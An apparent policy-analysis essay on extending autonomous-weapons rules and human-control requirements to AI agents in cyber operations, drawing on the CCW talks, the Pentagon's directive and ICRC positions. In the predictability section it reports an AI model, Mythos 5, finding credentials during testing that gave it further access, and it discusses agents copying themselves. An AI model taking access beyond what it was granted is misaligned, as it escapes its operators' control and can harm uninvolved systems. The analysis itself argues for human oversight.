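Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries wanted a draft in 2027. Løvold also reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in a UN General Assembly committee in late October.

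The Review Conference met from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate's wording changed. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and omitted the other phrase.

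States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not decide what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Any state can still block a binding protocol, because the CCW works by consensus.

Austria had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more discussion without one would not resolve the remaining issues. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. ThePrint reported in March that the United States also opposed new binding rules and considered existing law sufficient. Türkiye did not want the experts' work to lead towards a binding instrument, and said that references to human judgement and control should not require constant direct control of a weapon. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

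State A's lawyers therefore have no new treaty to apply by analogy. They can use the experts' text as a list of ideas, but it does not add to State A's obligations.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of cyber capabilities

US policy explicitly separates autonomous weapons from cyber operations. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, did not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", as Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* reported at the time. The current version, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

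Nextgov linked the 2012 exclusion to the Pentagon's wish to respond to threats quickly and to its shortage of specialists who could run operations manually. It also described Plan X, a programme that asked developers how planners could mark actions for software to carry out "without operator monitoring". This explains why the exclusion was useful, but it is Nextgov's interpretation, not an official reason.

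In 2023, Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that the department saw no need to add cyber systems to its directive on autonomous weapon systems because several other policies already governed them. He did not identify those policies in the remarks quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. The Air Force's legal review of cyber capabilities may be one of them, but it exempts tools that only provide access.

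The exclusion matters because the directive otherwise covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force". It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change in the intended targets can require new approval, which would be a useful condition for State A's model.

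Removing the exclusion would not necessarily bring every cyber tool before those officials. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and a tool for wiping databases might qualify for that exemption.

There is no clear public sign that the Pentagon revised the cyber exclusion in 2026, although people were debating its definitions of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

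### Three sets of talks at the UN

The UN discusses cyber operations separately from autonomous weapons, as part of the security of information and communications technology. An open-ended working group on this subject adopted its final report in July 2025 (UN OEWG, 2025). The report established a permanent Global Mechanism to continue the work (IISD).

The UN's cyber framework includes 11 voluntary norms, which a group of government experts developed in 2015 and all UN members later reaffirmed. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* lists respect for international law and the protection of critical infrastructure among these norms. A different group discusses autonomous weapons.

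States began a third set of talks, on military AI in general, with informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says the talks could form the basis for a single, more permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance to make rules together is likely to be an obstacle.

| UN talks | Latest result | Legal force | Does State A's ranking model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
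| Autonomous weapons (CCW) | A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument | Undecided | Only as part of a lethal weapon system |
| ICT security | A permanent Global Mechanism | The norms are voluntary | Yes, as part of a cyber operation |
| Military AI | Informal exchanges in June 2026 | None so far | Yes, as a decision-support system |

Machine-learned target selection in cyber operations falls within two sets of talks, but neither has rules for it. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* finds that the overlap between AI and ICT security does not clearly fit the UN's framework for cyberspace, which covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building. It suggests that states use the Global Mechanism to discuss this gap. Progress may be slow, since Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026) judged that the working group's final report contained little that was new.

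### What the Red Cross wants

In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that they wanted to ban some of these weapons and limit where, when and for how long states could use the others. They renewed the appeal in August 2026.

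The ICRC's policy is to prohibit only two categories of autonomous weapons, those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. Gisel, an ICRC official, told Al-Monitor (2026) that bans were essential for both.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiations but criticised it for not banning the targeting of people and for dropping an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. State A's haulage firm presents the same problem.

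The ICRC's policy on military AI is broader than its proposals for a weapons treaty. The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* calls for human control and judgement in every decision that risks the life or dignity of people affected by conflict. In a separate explanation, the ICRC lists cyber operations, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons as military uses of AI.

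Three days after the Review Conference ended, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should take hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). "Technology or method" is broad enough to cover an AI agent in a cyber operation, even if lawyers never agree that it is a weapon.

### Predictability

The demand for predictable effects carries over well. The 2025 draft would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The ICRC treats this rule as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, which also covers cyber attacks.

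An agent's reach is harder to predict than a missile's because the agent may find credentials that give it further access, as Mythos 5 did during testing. State A's commander would have to consider what the agent might do with any access it could find, or use technical controls to block credentials that its operators had not supplied.

The draft's rule against changing mission parameters therefore needs rewording for networks, so that it restricts new access as well as new instructions. Even if State A switched off learning and left the agent's instructions unchanged, the agent could still use a stolen password to reach systems that nobody had considered.

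Destructive cyber operations are also harder to test realistically. A missile's makers can fire it at a real tank on a test range, but State A cannot rehearse a destructive operation on State B's live network without attacking it. State A can test on a copy, but the copy may lack connections that State A doesn't know about.

### Limits on duration and area

A time limit is easy to build into software, as Stuxnet's expiry date showed, but it restricts a fast agent much less than a slow weapon. In six hours, a drone that needs five minutes per engagement could carry out at most 72, while an agent that needs two seconds per system could disable 10,800. State A would therefore also need to limit the number of engagements.

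State A would also have to define what counts as one engagement. Shutting down one shared server might disable 100 customers' systems, so State A should count the systems that stop working, not just the commands sent. If the agent can start copies of itself, the limit must apply to all of them together. Otherwise, ten copies that could each disable 20 systems could disable 200 in total.

Geographical limits carry over poorly to cyber operations. A commander can keep a drone over empty desert and be fairly sure that no school is there. In a network, two machines in the same building may be unrelated, while a server may support clinics hundreds of kilometres away. The cyber equivalent of a geographical limit is a list of the machines, accounts and connections that the agent may use.

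Suppose a hosting company has a block of 256 addresses, four of which belong to an air force supplier. An agent limited to that block could still reach the other 252. State A should list the four addresses and recheck who is using them just before the agent acts. Physical location still matters if a server may be in a neutral country.

### Bans on targeting people

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. Its working paper cites the danger to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. This argument does not apply to most of State A's targets because they are systems such as databases, not people.

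The debate on autonomous weapons does carry over to cyber operations when software is meant to hurt someone. If an agent searched for a particular officer's medical implant and tried to stop the device, the target would be a person even though the means were digital. The debate also applies if a model tracks an officer's phone and passes the location to an autonomous missile.

States would need to take care if they extended the proposed wording to cyber tools. A literal ban on tools triggered by a person's presence could cover DeepLocker, which can recognise a face or voice, even if it only wiped a laptop. The same ban could miss an agent that identified a hospital ventilator by its serial number. A better rule for cyber operations would cover those intended to kill or injure someone. It would not cover espionage, even if a model chose which official's emails to read.

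### Human dignity

The 2026 joint appeal calls the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports. The objection is to letting a machine select a person to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would.

That objection has no obvious force when an agent selects a stock database. It is harder to apply when the database's failure closes a clinic and a patient dies. The patient's death matters as much as any other, but the machine did not select the patient. The more natural complaint is that State A failed to foresee or avoid the harm, which the rules on proportionality and precautions already address.

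One could reply that people should decide whenever lives are at risk, whether or not a machine picks the victims. The ICRC's broader policy on military AI takes that approach. This approach would require human judgement before State A disabled a server that clinics depend on, but perhaps not before it wiped an isolated military database. The dignity argument therefore supports human control over some cyber operations but is too narrow a basis for rules on all of them.

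### Time to intervene

People need a way to stop an agent as much as they need a way to stop a drone. The 2025 draft accepts either timely deactivation by people or a built-in mechanism such as self-deactivation. A built-in mechanism is important for cyber operations because operators may lose contact with their software or avoid contacting it for fear of detection. Plan X's developers also had to consider how a mission could continue if communications failed.

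Suppose State A's agent disables a system every two seconds and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the agent. It could disable about 15 systems in that time. With a 30-second pause between systems, it would disable roughly one. Attacking 20 approved databases would then take just under ten minutes instead of about 40 seconds.

This delay would often be acceptable against suppliers, though it would give State B more time to react. If surprise was essential, State A might attack the databases all at once, but it would then have to rely on checks made beforehand. Slowing down would also work badly for software that defends a hospital network against fast-moving malware.

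An operator can sometimes undo a cyber operation, which is rarely possible with an explosion. This strengthens the case for human intervention in cyber operations, because a late correction can still reduce the harm. However, a stop command is of little use if it doesn't reach every copy of the software.

### Accountability

Under the 2025 draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This applies unchanged to cyber operations, because IHL imposes duties on states and people, whatever tool they use.

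Finding out what happened is harder after a cyber operation than after a drone strike. People near a building hit by a drone know there was an attack and may be able to demand an investigation. A haulage firm that loses its bookings might assume that its own software failed. The draft calls for internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may involve violations of IHL, but if State A waited for a complaint, it might never open an investigation. State A should therefore check a sample of its cyber operations, including ones that appeared to succeed.

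Outside scrutiny may be limited even if the victim suspects State A. Türkiye said that the experts' report should not require states to share source code or training data. States have legitimate reasons to protect this information, but an investigator would often need it to explain why a model nominated a particular system.

### Common rules or separate ones?

Suppose State A's model nominates an air force depot as a target, and the commander can send either an autonomous drone to bomb the building or an AI agent to wipe its database. Someone has to verify the depot's status in either case. The best argument for common rules is that if strict rules on human control covered only the drone, State A could avoid them by choosing the agent.

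The incentive could sometimes help civilians, because wiping the database may endanger fewer people than bombing the building. But easier approval might also lead State A to attack many more targets than it would have bombed, and the added harm could outweigh the benefit.

One argument for separate rules is that states disagree about when a cyber operation legally counts as an attack, so a treaty covering both autonomous weapons and cyber operations would have to settle that dispute or work around it. Limits written for physical weapons could also give false reassurance if states applied them unchanged to networks, as the example of the 256 addresses shows. Adding cyber operations to the CCW talks would probably make consensus even less likely, since the United States excludes them from its own directive.

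It seems better to apply the same duties to autonomous weapons and cyber operations, but with different technical measures for each. For instance, every commander should have to limit what an autonomous system can attack. A drone could be limited to an area and a period of time, while a cyber agent would be limited to a list of systems and a maximum number of engagements. States could adopt such measures in their own military policies without waiting for a treaty.

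Lessons from cyber operations can also apply to other military uses of AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study, examines what the UN's work on ICT security can offer future talks on military AI. It highlights convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

States could agree on whom to contact if an AI agent appeared in the wrong network. The affected state could then tell the state that launched the agent about the mistake while there was still time to stop it, and neither would have to disclose its code. They would not need to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

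The voluntary cyber norms that government experts developed in 2015 are a less encouraging model for restraining attacks. NotPetya spread across the world two years later. The norms may help states communicate and criticise reckless operations, but they give no right to compensation to a company whose computers have been destroyed.
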